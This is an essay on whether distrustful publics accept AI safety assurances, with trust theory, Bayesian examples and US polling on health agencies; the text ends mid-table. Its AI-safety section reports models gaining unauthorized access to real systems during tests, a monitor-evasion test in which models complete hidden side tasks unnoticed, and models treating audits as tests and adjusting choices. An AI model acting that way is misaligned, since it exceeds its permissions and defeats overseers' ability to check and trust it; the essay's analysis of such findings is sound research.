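# Whether low-trust publics accept expert and regulator claims that AI systems are safe

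## AI safety claims and the publics asked to accept them

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish statements about how dangerous those systems are, and government bodies and outside experts increasingly publish their own. A safety assurance is a public statement by a company, expert body or regulator that a product or system is safe enough for a stated use. Few of the people who hear such a statement can test it, so they decide whether to rely on whoever makes it. In the United States, they now make that decision after a pandemic during which confidence in scientists and health agencies fell and split along party lines.

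The AI company Anthropic gave one such assurance on September 1, 2026, in its *System Card* (2026), a document of some 200 pages on the tests it ran on a new model before release. The model had two versions: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser restrictions, for vetted organizations. The company concluded that "the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its makers and users did not intend.

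A person with no technical training could check at least the wording of the risk rating and how it has changed. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" until August 2026, when it moved to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader could also find that in June Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of an earlier model's card from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Before the correction, nobody outside the company could independently tell which rating was right.

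The incidents are easier to understand than the rating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the company disclosed on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a further incident from its own testing, so for that one, at least, the public has more than the developer's word. In every case, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

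The argument behind the rating is difficult for a layperson to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases it on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do things unnoticed. One test of that claim, LinuxArena, measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitoring system catching it. Mythos 5.1 managed this 22% of the time when it answered without first reasoning at length, and 13.9% of the time when it did reason. An older model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both conditions, against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic judged that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight than the old one. That may well be right, but a layperson can only compare the percentages. Checking the judgment also requires a view on how good the monitors are and how closely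 the test resembles real sabotage.

Experts cannot see some of the evidence either. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, summarized its staff's experience of the model's mistakes without quoting examples, and redacted many of its indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Experienced readers of these documents therefore rely on judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low for the next model in the series, but disputed a separate decision about AI's capacity to automate research. He said such ratings come down to "vibes" once the data are in, but that the resulting decisions are mostly good.

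### Who vouches, and for what

Developers, government bodies and outside auditors all give assurances about AI, but they differ in their access, incentives and powers. A developer knows the most about its own system and has the most to gain from a favorable verdict. An outside auditor has less at stake in the product but depends on the developer for access. Government bodies are either institutes, which test and advise, or regulators, which can compel developers to act and can keep a product off the market by refusing to approve it. AISI, an institute, stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

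An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and anyone can run one, including the developer. Even a careful evaluation may change nothing. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether the developer's safety claims and practices hold up. A regulatory decision permits something, forbids it or attaches conditions, and it is legally binding even when the evidence for it is thin.

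Work by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, shows that a casual reader could easily confuse an evaluation with an audit. In one evaluation, METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days and reported on its ability to do AI research, noting that it had not set out to verify whether the model stayed within any threshold in Anthropic's policies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came closer to an audit because it examined the company's reasoning. However, it was based on the report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither. The word "independent" covers a range of such terms. METR (2026) let Anthropic edit its summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 before signing off on the text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October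 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard. They want auditors to verify developers' claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", and to examine the whole company, because risk also arises from its computing hardware, security and decision-making, which testing a model in isolation cannot assess. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Several of the authors work for organizations that assess AI systems and so have a stake in the proposal, but their point about confidentiality seems hard to avoid. If people cannot see or interpret the evidence, better auditing still requires them to trust someone, though that is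 now the auditor rather than the developer. A certification label, a simple mark telling users that a system passed an audit or met a standard, gives people less to read but requires the same trust.

### Trust, acceptance and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone's word without checking it. Being trustworthy means being competent, honest and free to say no. People can trust a source that is not trustworthy. From 1996 Purdue Pharma promoted OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, as less addictive than rival drugs, and many doctors believed the company and prescribed the drug. In 2007 an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. The value of a campaign to raise trust in a safety assurance therefore depends on whether the assurance is sound.

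Acceptance means going along with an assurance, in belief or in behavior, for whatever reason. In 2021 the Houston Methodist hospital system made COVID vaccination a condition of employment, and 153 of its roughly 26,000 employees resigned or lost their jobs over it. Nearly everyone else complied. Some were glad to, while others needed the salary and thought the hospital had no right to ask. Both groups look the same in vaccination records, but the reluctant employees accepted the requirement without seeing it as legitimate. A decision is legitimate when people have good reason to abide by it, even if they disagree with it, as when the supporters of a losing candidate recognize the winner of a fair election.

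Acceptance is even harder to judge with AI. People who use a chatbot because their employer installed it act as if they accept the claim that it is safe, but they may never have heard that claim. Assurances about catastrophic risk also concern people who do not use the product, and who therefore cannot show that they reject the assurance by refusing to use it.

A low-trust public is a sizeable group, often defined by party, in which most members doubt the institution giving the assurance. A group can distrust one institution while trusting another. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 65% of Republicans expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 90% of Democrats. By that measure, Republicans are not a low-trust public with respect to scientists in general. Business leaders and elected officials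 drew the least confidence of all the groups in the survey, so companies and ministers start at a disadvantage when they offer assurances.

### The comparison with health agencies

Much of the evidence on how divided publics respond to official assurances comes from American health policy, where three bodies have separate roles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether manufacturers may sell a drug or vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get a vaccine and when, and advises on matters such as masks. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, votes on vaccine recommendations, which the CDC's director may adopt or reject. In September 2021, for instance, the director recommended booster shots for people in high-risk jobs after the committee had voted against them. CDC recommendations affect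 which vaccines insurers must cover and which ones states require for schoolchildren, but they do not themselves oblige anyone to be vaccinated.

COVID put all three in public view. Early in 2020 the CDC told healthy people that they did not need masks, but on April 3 it recommended cloth face coverings. On December 11, 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the FDA gave the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine an emergency authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. Within two days ACIP had voted to recommend the vaccine and the CDC's director had agreed. The Biden administration then ran most of the rollout. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated people that they could go without masks in most settings, and in July, as the Delta variant spread, it asked many of them to wear masks indoors again. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August. In September President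 Biden announced vaccination rules for large employers and health workers. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers but let the rule for health workers stand. In August 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, conceded that the agency had fallen short in the pandemic. The federal public health emergency ended in May 2023.

In February 2025 the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary, with authority over the CDC and the FDA. In May he announced that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and began appointing replacements. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. Democrats, who had trusted the CDC more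 than Republicans had, began to doubt it. The CDC, the FDA and ACIP kept their names and formal powers while the people speaking for them changed, so the same answer to "do you trust the CDC?" may express opposite views in 2021 and 2025.

This history is useful for studying AI because in both fields the claims are technical, the people making them know far more than the people hearing them, and mistakes can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Health also has years of data on what people did as well as what they told pollsters, which AI does not yet have. Britain also has one agency to authorize vaccines and a separate committee to advise on their use, but findings that depend on American party loyalty may mean little in countries where trust in health agencies follows party less closely.

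A larger weakness is in the assurances themselves. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group later fell ill with confirmed COVID. Critics and supporters could argue over the same two numbers. The contrast with AI safety claims has limits, since a trial of that size could not detect very rare side effects and this one was not designed to show whether the vaccine stopped transmission. But the researchers had decided in advance what would count as success, and they tested the same product that the public received.

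AI safety claims can quickly go out of date, and the public may be unable to check them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the September models on November 9, ten weeks after the assurance about those models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the new public version blocked about 55% fewer requests than the old one in early testing, while the company maintained that its safeguards were just as robust. A regular user might notice fewer blocked requests but cannot check whether the safeguards are as robust. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

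There is also no settled test of whether an AI system is safe, and an AI system, unlike a vaccine, may recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) drew attention to Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gave no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without one, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

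### How researchers measure acceptance

Studies of public opinion about safety assurances use three methods that are easy to confuse. One is the survey, which can show that supporters of one political party trust an agency less than supporters of the other, and whether the gap is growing. A survey cannot show what would change anyone's mind, because people who differ in trust also differ in many other ways.

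A survey experiment measures how messages affect belief by randomly assigning respondents to read different ones. Half might read that a developer has declared its model safe, and the other half that an outside auditor has. Because assignment is random, a difference in average belief larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. The usual doubt is whether the effect of reading a paragraph once lasts beyond the survey, or persists after respondents hear a politician contradict it.

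In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. A respondent might see two imaginary AI oversight bodies that differ in who pays for them, who appoints their members and whether they can block a release. The respondent picks one, then does the same with new pairs. Suppose people pick bodies that can block a release 58% of the time and bodies that can't 42% of the time. Because the other features vary independently, they even out across the two kinds of body, so the 16-point gap measures the average effect of that power on people's choices. This average can mislead where publics are divided. If a feature attracts Democrats and repels Republicans by the same amount, and the sample has equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero. Only separate estimates for each party will show that the feature mattered to both.

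## Why people believe or reject an official assurance

Surveys and experiments can show that part of the public rejected an assurance, but explaining why takes a theory of what people react to. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several theories, mostly from research on workplaces, courts, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Some think listeners judge the speaker's qualities. Others think listeners look for shared values or a fair process, or interpret the evidence through the views of their own group. A certifier who wanted to be believed would act differently depending on which theory is right.

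### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Aristotle thought that listeners judge a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier research on trust and similarly concluded that people seem trustworthy when they show ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is specific to a field, so a brilliant analyst may not be trusted to deal with an important customer. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person deciding whether to trust finds acceptable, which usually rules out someone whose only principle is profit, even if they follow it consistently. Benevolence means wishing that person well for reasons other than gain. Some people are also more willing than others to trust someone they know nothing about.

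Mayer and colleagues wrote mainly about bosses and employees, who can watch each other at work. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, tested whether laypeople draw the same distinctions about experts they have never met. In one experiment, 137 people in Germany, most of them young and well educated, read a blog post about neurology and rated six possible authors on scales from 1 to 7. They gave a second-year medical student 3.80 for expertise and 4.62 for integrity. A research neurologist who had reportedly withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results got 4.75 for expertise but 2.40 for integrity. Another, accused of releasing a drug for profit without properly studying its side effects, got 2.41 for integrity and 1.88 for benevolence.

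The descriptions were blunt, and participants' ratings of integrity and benevolence largely moved together. Still, the results suggest that when an AI company publishes more test results, it mainly demonstrates ability, which may do little for people who doubt its motives. Evidence can partly make up for missing trust if people can follow it. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows* (Kikut, Zalm and Trzebiński, 2023) reports an experiment with about 400 American parents, in which trial results helped a doctor's pro-vaccine message more when the doctor had not appealed to trust.

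### Shared values

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in their 1995 book *Social Trust* that judging an institution's competence and honesty takes more information than most people have. They proposed that people instead ask the easier question of whether the institution seems to want what they want on the issue. If they are right, a regulator with an excellent record could still fail to win the trust of people who think its goals differ from theirs.

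*Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) found support for the idea among students in Zürich who were asked about pesticides, nuclear power and an artificial sweetener. *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) surveyed 1,001 Swiss citizens about gene technology. The data fit well with a statistical model in which people who trust the institutions using the technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and therefore accept it more readily. However, women in the sample trusted the institutions more than men did but accepted the technology less, apparently because they saw less benefit in it. Trust may therefore do little to increase acceptance if people see no benefit in the product.

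A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether trust or attitude came first. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl report an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They found that people's existing attitudes to genetically modified food shaped which sources they trusted, rather than the reverse. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist concluded that most studies in the field provide little evidence about causes and that the importance of trust varies by hazard and group.

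*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) provides better causal evidence. In the study, 152 London students estimated the yearly risk of dying from activities such as scuba diving or construction work, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organization. One adviser was more accurate. Profiles also showed one adviser giving the same answers as the student to five questions about values, and the other giving the opposite answers. Accuracy and shared values each raised trust, and neither effect depended on the other. But the students saw the correct figure after each of their first 16 estimates, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. Nobody can show the public the correct figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so shared values probably matter more when people judge assurances about that risk.

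### What listeners learn from a verdict

A small calculation shows how much depends on what a listener thinks of the certifier. Suppose a listener gives an AI system a 60% chance of being safe, and then hears a certifier declare it safe. Let *a* be the probability, in the listener's view, that the certifier would say "safe" if the system were safe. Let *b* be the probability that the certifier would say "safe" if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the listener's belief should now be

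0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*)

The top line is the chance that the system is safe and the certifier says so. The bottom line adds the chance that the system is unsafe and the certifier says "safe" anyway. For a refusal, the same formula applies with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *a* and *b*. Here are three listeners who start at 60% and differ only in their view of the certifier:

| Listener | *a* | *b* | Belief after "safe" | Belief after a refusal |
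| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.1 | 93% | 8% |
| Cynical | 0.95 | 0.9 | 61% | 43% |
| Hostile | 0.8 | 1 | 55% | 100% |

The trusting listener learns a lot from either verdict. The cynical listener thinks the certifier approves nearly everything, so an approval raises their belief that the system is safe by one point, while a refusal lowers it by 17. The hostile listener becomes less confident after hearing "safe", a reaction known as backlash. This requires an odd belief, that the certifier approves every unsafe system and blocks one safe system in five. Taken literally, that belief would also make a refusal proof of safety, because only safe systems would ever be refused. A person might still believe this of an agency they thought was protecting bad products from better rivals.

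When *a* and *b* are equal, the verdict does not change what listeners believe. If they think a certifier cannot say no, both numbers are 1 and belief stays at 60%, however good the tests were. Approval from a certifier they see as almost unable to say no barely changes their belief.

Better testing does little to reassure a listener who thinks the certifier hides bad results. Suppose the tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, and the cynical listener thinks the certifier would hide eight out of nine of those findings. The certifier would then pass 90% of unsafe systems, 10% by mistake and 80% on purpose. Perfect tests would raise the listener's confidence in a "safe" verdict only from 61% to 62%. With the original tests, convincing the listener that the certifier would report every finding would raise it to 93%. Anthropic's veto over METR's review similarly matters even though it was unused,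 because a reader who knows that a developer can block a bad review has reason to discount a good one.

In a 1993 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news, and Slovic concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The only good news that made much difference was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

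Slovic's asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose good managers have a scandal once in a hundred years, on average, and bad managers once in five. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a plant's managers are good should be 55% confident after a quiet year but only 5% confident after a scandal. After the scandal, it would take about 14 quiet years to get back to 50%, unless the plant replaced its managers. But the students were responding to imaginary headlines, so the study does not show how long real distrust lasts.

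### Accepting a decision one dislikes

People may also go along with a decision they think is wrong if they think the authorities reached it fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who has long studied this possibility, listed what people look for in a court or a police officer in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (2007): a chance to state their case, neutral decisions based on facts and consistent rules, respectful treatment, and signs that the authorities sincerely want to do what is best. He drew partly on interviews that he and Yuen Huo conducted with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles, most of whom had recently dealt with the police.

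Tyler concluded that people's acceptance of a decision depends more on whether the procedure was fair than on whether they won. He found this among both winners and losers, and across ethnic and income groups. The theory is attractive for divided publics because people who disagree sharply about which result would be fair often agree about what a fair hearing looks like.

It is less clear that the finding extends to AI. Much of the evidence comes from what people said after the event, and someone who has accepted a decision may remember the process more favorably. The people Tyler studied had also met the authorities in person, whereas most people would know an AI auditor only from the news. One part of Tyler's theory is trust in the authorities' motives, which a low-trust public lacks. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, extended the theory to public health and put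 most weight on whether people trust the motives of agencies such as the FDA and the CDC. A distrusted agency can still give people a hearing, apply its rules consistently and treat them with respect, and those are probably the parts of the theory it can use.

### Group identity and parallel updating

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, argued that people disagree about facts on which scientists largely agree because they tend to form beliefs that suit their values, both about risk and about who is an expert. The researchers showed Americans a fictional author with strong academic credentials, varied his position at random, and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

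The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, gives some of the results. 88% of "egalitarian communitarians", who favor equality and collective action, accepted the author as an expert when he called global warming a high risk. Among "hierarchical individualists", who are comfortable with social rank and want government to leave people alone, 86% accepted him when he called it a low risk. When he said concealed handguns were dangerous, 80% of the first group and 23% of the second accepted him. If people choose their experts this way, announcing that most experts agree will not resolve much disagreement, because each side will count different people as experts.

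Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people update in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their party, and disputes the common view that persuasive information often backfires. In 20 earlier survey experiments (Coppock, 2016), people's views moved slightly toward the information they received, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, found the same pattern for facts about COVID vaccines, but not for endorsements by politicians.

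These accounts are more compatible than they look. Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that a system is safe and a skeptic is only 20% sure. Both think the certifier is equally likely to be honest or captured by the industry. An honest certifier would call an unsafe system safe 10% of the time (*b* = 0.1) and a captured one 90% of the time (*b* = 0.9), while either would call a safe system safe 95% of the time (*a* = 0.95). When the certifier says "safe", the optimist's confidence in the system rises to 94% and the skeptic's to 32%. But the optimist's confidence that the certifier is honest falls only from 50% to 48%, while the skeptic's falls to 23%, because the skeptic would have expected an honest certifier to refuse. They now disagree about whom to trust, much as Kahan's participants did, though neither has reasoned badly. The skeptic will also give less weight to the certifier's next assurance.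 An experiment that measured only belief about the system, and only once, would find both people moving in the same direction and miss their growing disagreement about the certifier.

How people respond to an AI safety assurance depends a good deal on whether it works more like information or more like an endorsement. An assurance such as "We judge the risk to be low" gives people little to consider except the speaker's standing, whereas a trial result gives them a fact, whoever reports it. I therefore expect such assurances to divide people more than vaccine facts do.

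### Predictions for divided publics

Several of these theories could be right at once, since one may explain why two parties differ in trust and another may explain how they respond to news. But the theories make different predictions, which researchers can test using surveys, experiments and the history of regulators.

| What drives acceptance | What should happen in a divided public | What would count against it |
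| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence, honesty, goodwill | Both parties trust a certifier more after it publishes an unwelcome result | Trust swings with elections while the certifier's conduct stays the same |
| Shared values | The parties swap places when new leaders take over an agency | Both parties' trust moves together through a change of government |
| Trust is easier to lose than to win | One visible failure outweighs years of good work | Trust recovers soon after a failure, with the same people in charge |
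| Fair procedure | Losers in both parties accept a decision after a real hearing | Acceptance depends only on whether people like the verdict |
| Group identity | Each side rejects experts who contradict it, and more information widens the gap | Evidence from the other side's experts persuades people |
| Parallel updating | Both parties move the same way by similar amounts, and the gap stays | One party moves the opposite way, or hardly moves while the other shifts a lot |

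If new leaders change how an agency works after an election, people may have reason to revise their view of its competence and honesty. So if two groups swapped levels of trust in the agency, that would not prove they were judging by values alone.

### Whether more trust is the right aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks trying to raise trust is a mistake. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she argued that trust benefits the people who give it only if they give it to the trustworthy. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much, and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine trusted it too little. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she described the proper aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

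O'Neill is skeptical of polls about trust. In a British poll from 2007, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. But someone can trust doctors in general and rightly distrust the one who treated them badly. People need to judge whether a particular claim by a particular person is reliable, and other people's attitudes are poor evidence of that. O'Neill called the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction", which seems too strong, because a health agency that needs nearly all parents to vaccinate their children has to know how many will refuse, whether or not they are right to.

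O'Neill argued that an audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use to decide whether to trust them. She thought many systems of accountability fail to do the second, and some fail to do either. Patients, for example, sign consent forms they cannot understand. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat exam grades in every subject as equivalent. She also rejected the compromise of detailed audits for professionals and public relations for everyone else. By her standard, a 200-page system card gives the public little it can use, and a certification label may leave out too much.

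She did not say what counts as usable evidence in each field. For AI, the most usable evidence may be facts about the certifier, such as who pays it, whether it can block a release and how often it has. A layperson can understand these facts without understanding the tests, and they bear directly on *b*.

Distrust may also be correct. Suppose that 60% of systems are safe and the cynical listener is right about the certifier, but a campaign persuades the public to see the certifier as the trusting listener does. People will then expect about 7 of every 100 approved systems to be unsafe, when about 39 will be. The campaign will have raised acceptance and made people worse judges of their own risk. To tell whether a group is mistaken to distrust an agency, researchers need evidence about the agency as well as a survey of the group.

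### Deciding for people who reject the experts

Even if the experts are right, it does not follow that they may decide when much of the public rejects their claims. As the philosopher David Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and superior knowledge does not provide one when people reasonably disagree about who has it. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave experts a stronger claim. He argued that an authority is legitimate when people would do better, by their own reasons, to follow it than to rely on their own judgment. This condition can be met without people realizing it, but someone who distrusts the experts cannot tell that it is met, and a dishonest authority would also claim to meet it.

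Who bears the risk also matters. Tyler and Mentovich noted that restrictions on smoking became easier to justify once people recognized the harm to non-smokers. The same reasoning supports some vaccination rules over the objections of people who distrust the vaccine. It can also count against approving an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, because people who reject the regulator's assurance would bear the risk too and could not opt out. Refusing approval denies the system's benefits to people who wanted it, but those exposed to the risk against their will seem to me to have the stronger complaint if the possible harm is grave enough. Still, every dissenter cannot have a veto, since delaying a useful medical system may also lead to deaths.

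Citizens can accept a procedure without trusting its verdict, which is the most promising reply to Estlund's question. For example, people abide by acquittals they think are wrong. Mayer and colleagues made the related point that people can cooperate without trust if outside controls will punish deceit. A skeptic might abide by an AI regulator's approval if the regulator heard objections in public, published its reasons, could refuse approval, and had to reopen the case when new evidence appeared.

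The procedure would have to be fair as well as look fair. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, defined legitimacy as a psychological property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just. People can believe this about a polite hearing even if officials decided the outcome beforehand, but they have good reason to abide by the result only if their objections could have changed it.

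Even a fair procedure may not be enough to make people accept a decision about the gravest risks. Voters on the losing side can accept an election result partly because there will be another election. A regulator can withdraw an approval after a mistake, but if the mistake was catastrophic, the withdrawal won't help the people who objected.

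## Surveys of trust in scientists and health agencies since 2019

If people judge an agency by whether its leaders share their values, new leadership should produce a partisan reversal, a change in which American party trusts the agency more. Pollsters have asked about scientists and health agencies often enough since 2019 to check this, but the results depend on which group or agency they asked about and how they worded the question. Confidence in scientists fell early in the pandemic, mainly among Republicans, and has hardly moved since President Trump returned to office. Trust in the CDC fell again in 2025, mainly among Democrats. One large poll now shows Republicans trusting the CDC far more than Democrats do, which would be a partisan reversal. Other polls show only that the gap between the parties has narrowed.

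### Confidence in scientists

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. It most recently asked 5,111 adults in October 2025. The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", counting people who lean toward a party as members of it.

| | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Sep 2022 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 |
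| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 86 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 77 | 73 | 76 | 77 |
| Republicans | 82 | 85 | 77 | 63 | 63 | 61 | 66 | 65 |
| Democrats | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 86 | 88 | 90 |

Most of the fall in confidence in scientists came before the end of 2021. Republican confidence dropped 22 points in 20 months, while Democratic confidence dropped one point. Neither party's answers changed much after that, even when a new president took office, and Democrats remained more confident than Republicans. Republican confidence was 66% in the last autumn of the Biden administration and 65% a year later.

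Adding the top two answers together hides some movement among Democrats. The share with "a great deal" of confidence rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, fell to 37% by October 2023 and then recovered to 44%. Their strong confidence therefore shows a large drop if the series starts in late 2020 but none if it starts in 2019. The starting point matters less for Republicans, whose strong confidence halved from 27% in 2019 to 13% in 2025. Education does not seem to narrow the partisan gap. Among college graduates, 56% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% and 13% among people without a degree.

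Part of the fall in trust in scientists had little to do with science. Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists* reports that confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including scientists, police officers, business leaders and elected officials, declined between 2020 and 2023 and has not declined for any of them since.

Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, describes a longer series from the General Social Survey, an academic study that has asked Americans about their confidence in "the scientific community" since 1973. Throughout that period, more than 80% have expressed at least some confidence. That is higher than Pew's recent figures, perhaps because the survey offers only three answers ("a great deal", "some" and "hardly any"), so people with lukewarm confidence are likely to choose "some". The share with a great deal of confidence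 fell sharply in 2022. Democrats and Republicans had begun to diverge between about 2005 and 2010, so the pandemic widened an existing split.

### Whether the fall is American or general

The largest recent international study of trust in scientists is a survey that Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and about 240 colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023 and published in 2025. Nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries answered 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62. The United States ranked in the top third, even though trust in scientists had already fallen there. Scientists scored lowest on openness, which includes willingness to listen to feedback.

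Trust levels are hard to compare across countries. Trust was high in Nigeria and Kenya and low in Russia and Kazakhstan, but Mede told Pearson that people in some African countries may rate scientists highly because they compare them with governments they see as corrupt. The team also asked its questions only once, after the pandemic, so the study cannot show whether trust had fallen.

Repeated surveys show that strong trust in science and confidence in vaccines have also fallen outside the United States. In Britain, 84% of people still have at least some trust in science, but the share who trust it "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026. Strong trust fell less steeply in Pew's US surveys, though the questions differ. Heidi Larson's team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that people in 52 of 55 countries came to see vaccines for children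 as less important during the pandemic.

The link between political views and trust in scientists varies by country. In the 68-country study, people on the right trusted scientists less in the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Brazil. In some other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, lower trust went with left-wing views or had no link to politics. Mede attributes this variation to leaders with different agendas encouraging skepticism among their own voters.

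### Trust in the CDC

Polls by Ipsos for the news site Axios have tracked Americans' trust in the CDC's health information. In March 2020, 88% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in it. Ipsos' *Facing rising health insurance costs, Americans support increased government spending* (2026) reports that this share was 66% in December 2024, 62% in March 2025, 54% in October 2025 and 53% in October 2026. On this measure, most of the fall came before Trump's second term. The early losses left a wide gap between the parties. In March 2025, 86% of Democrats trusted the agency's information, compared with 42% of Republicans.

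The second fall began before Kennedy took charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveys the same panel of people repeatedly, found that 72% were confident in September 2024 that the CDC was providing trustworthy information about public health. By August 2026 the figure was 61%, and the share who were "very confident" had dropped from 29% to 13%. The center's *ASAPH W28 Government vs Non-Government Organizations Comparison Items* (2026), which includes the rounds in between, shows that confidence had already slipped to 67% in a round that closed on February 10, 2025, days before the Senate confirmed Kennedy. Nearly half of the drop therefore came before he could have changed anything at the agency.

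KFF, a health policy research organization, asks more narrowly about trust in the CDC "to provide reliable information about vaccines". KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults in January 2026 and found that 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, including 55% of Democrats, 46% of independents and 43% of Republicans. New leadership at the CDC had lowered trust among Democrats, from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. The trade publisher TechTarget gives KFF's 2023 figure for Republicans as 40%. Their three-point rise since then could be chance, because the margin of error is six points for each party.

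*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in a year. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. The poll surveyed 2,205 adults between March 19 and April 1, 2026.

### Why the polls disagree

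Three other polls weaken the claim that the parties have swapped places. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Omnibus SSRS* (2025), a one-off survey of 1,006 adults in November 2025, found that Democrats and Republicans had similar confidence in the CDC on vaccine safety. In March 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked 1,225 adults whether they trusted "current childhood vaccine recommendations set by the federal government", and the parties were again close. In the summer KFF found that Democrats were still slightly more likely than Republicans to trust the CDC for health information.

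| Poll | What people were asked about | All | Dem. | Rep. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos, March 2025 | CDC information on health topics | 62% | 86% | 42% |
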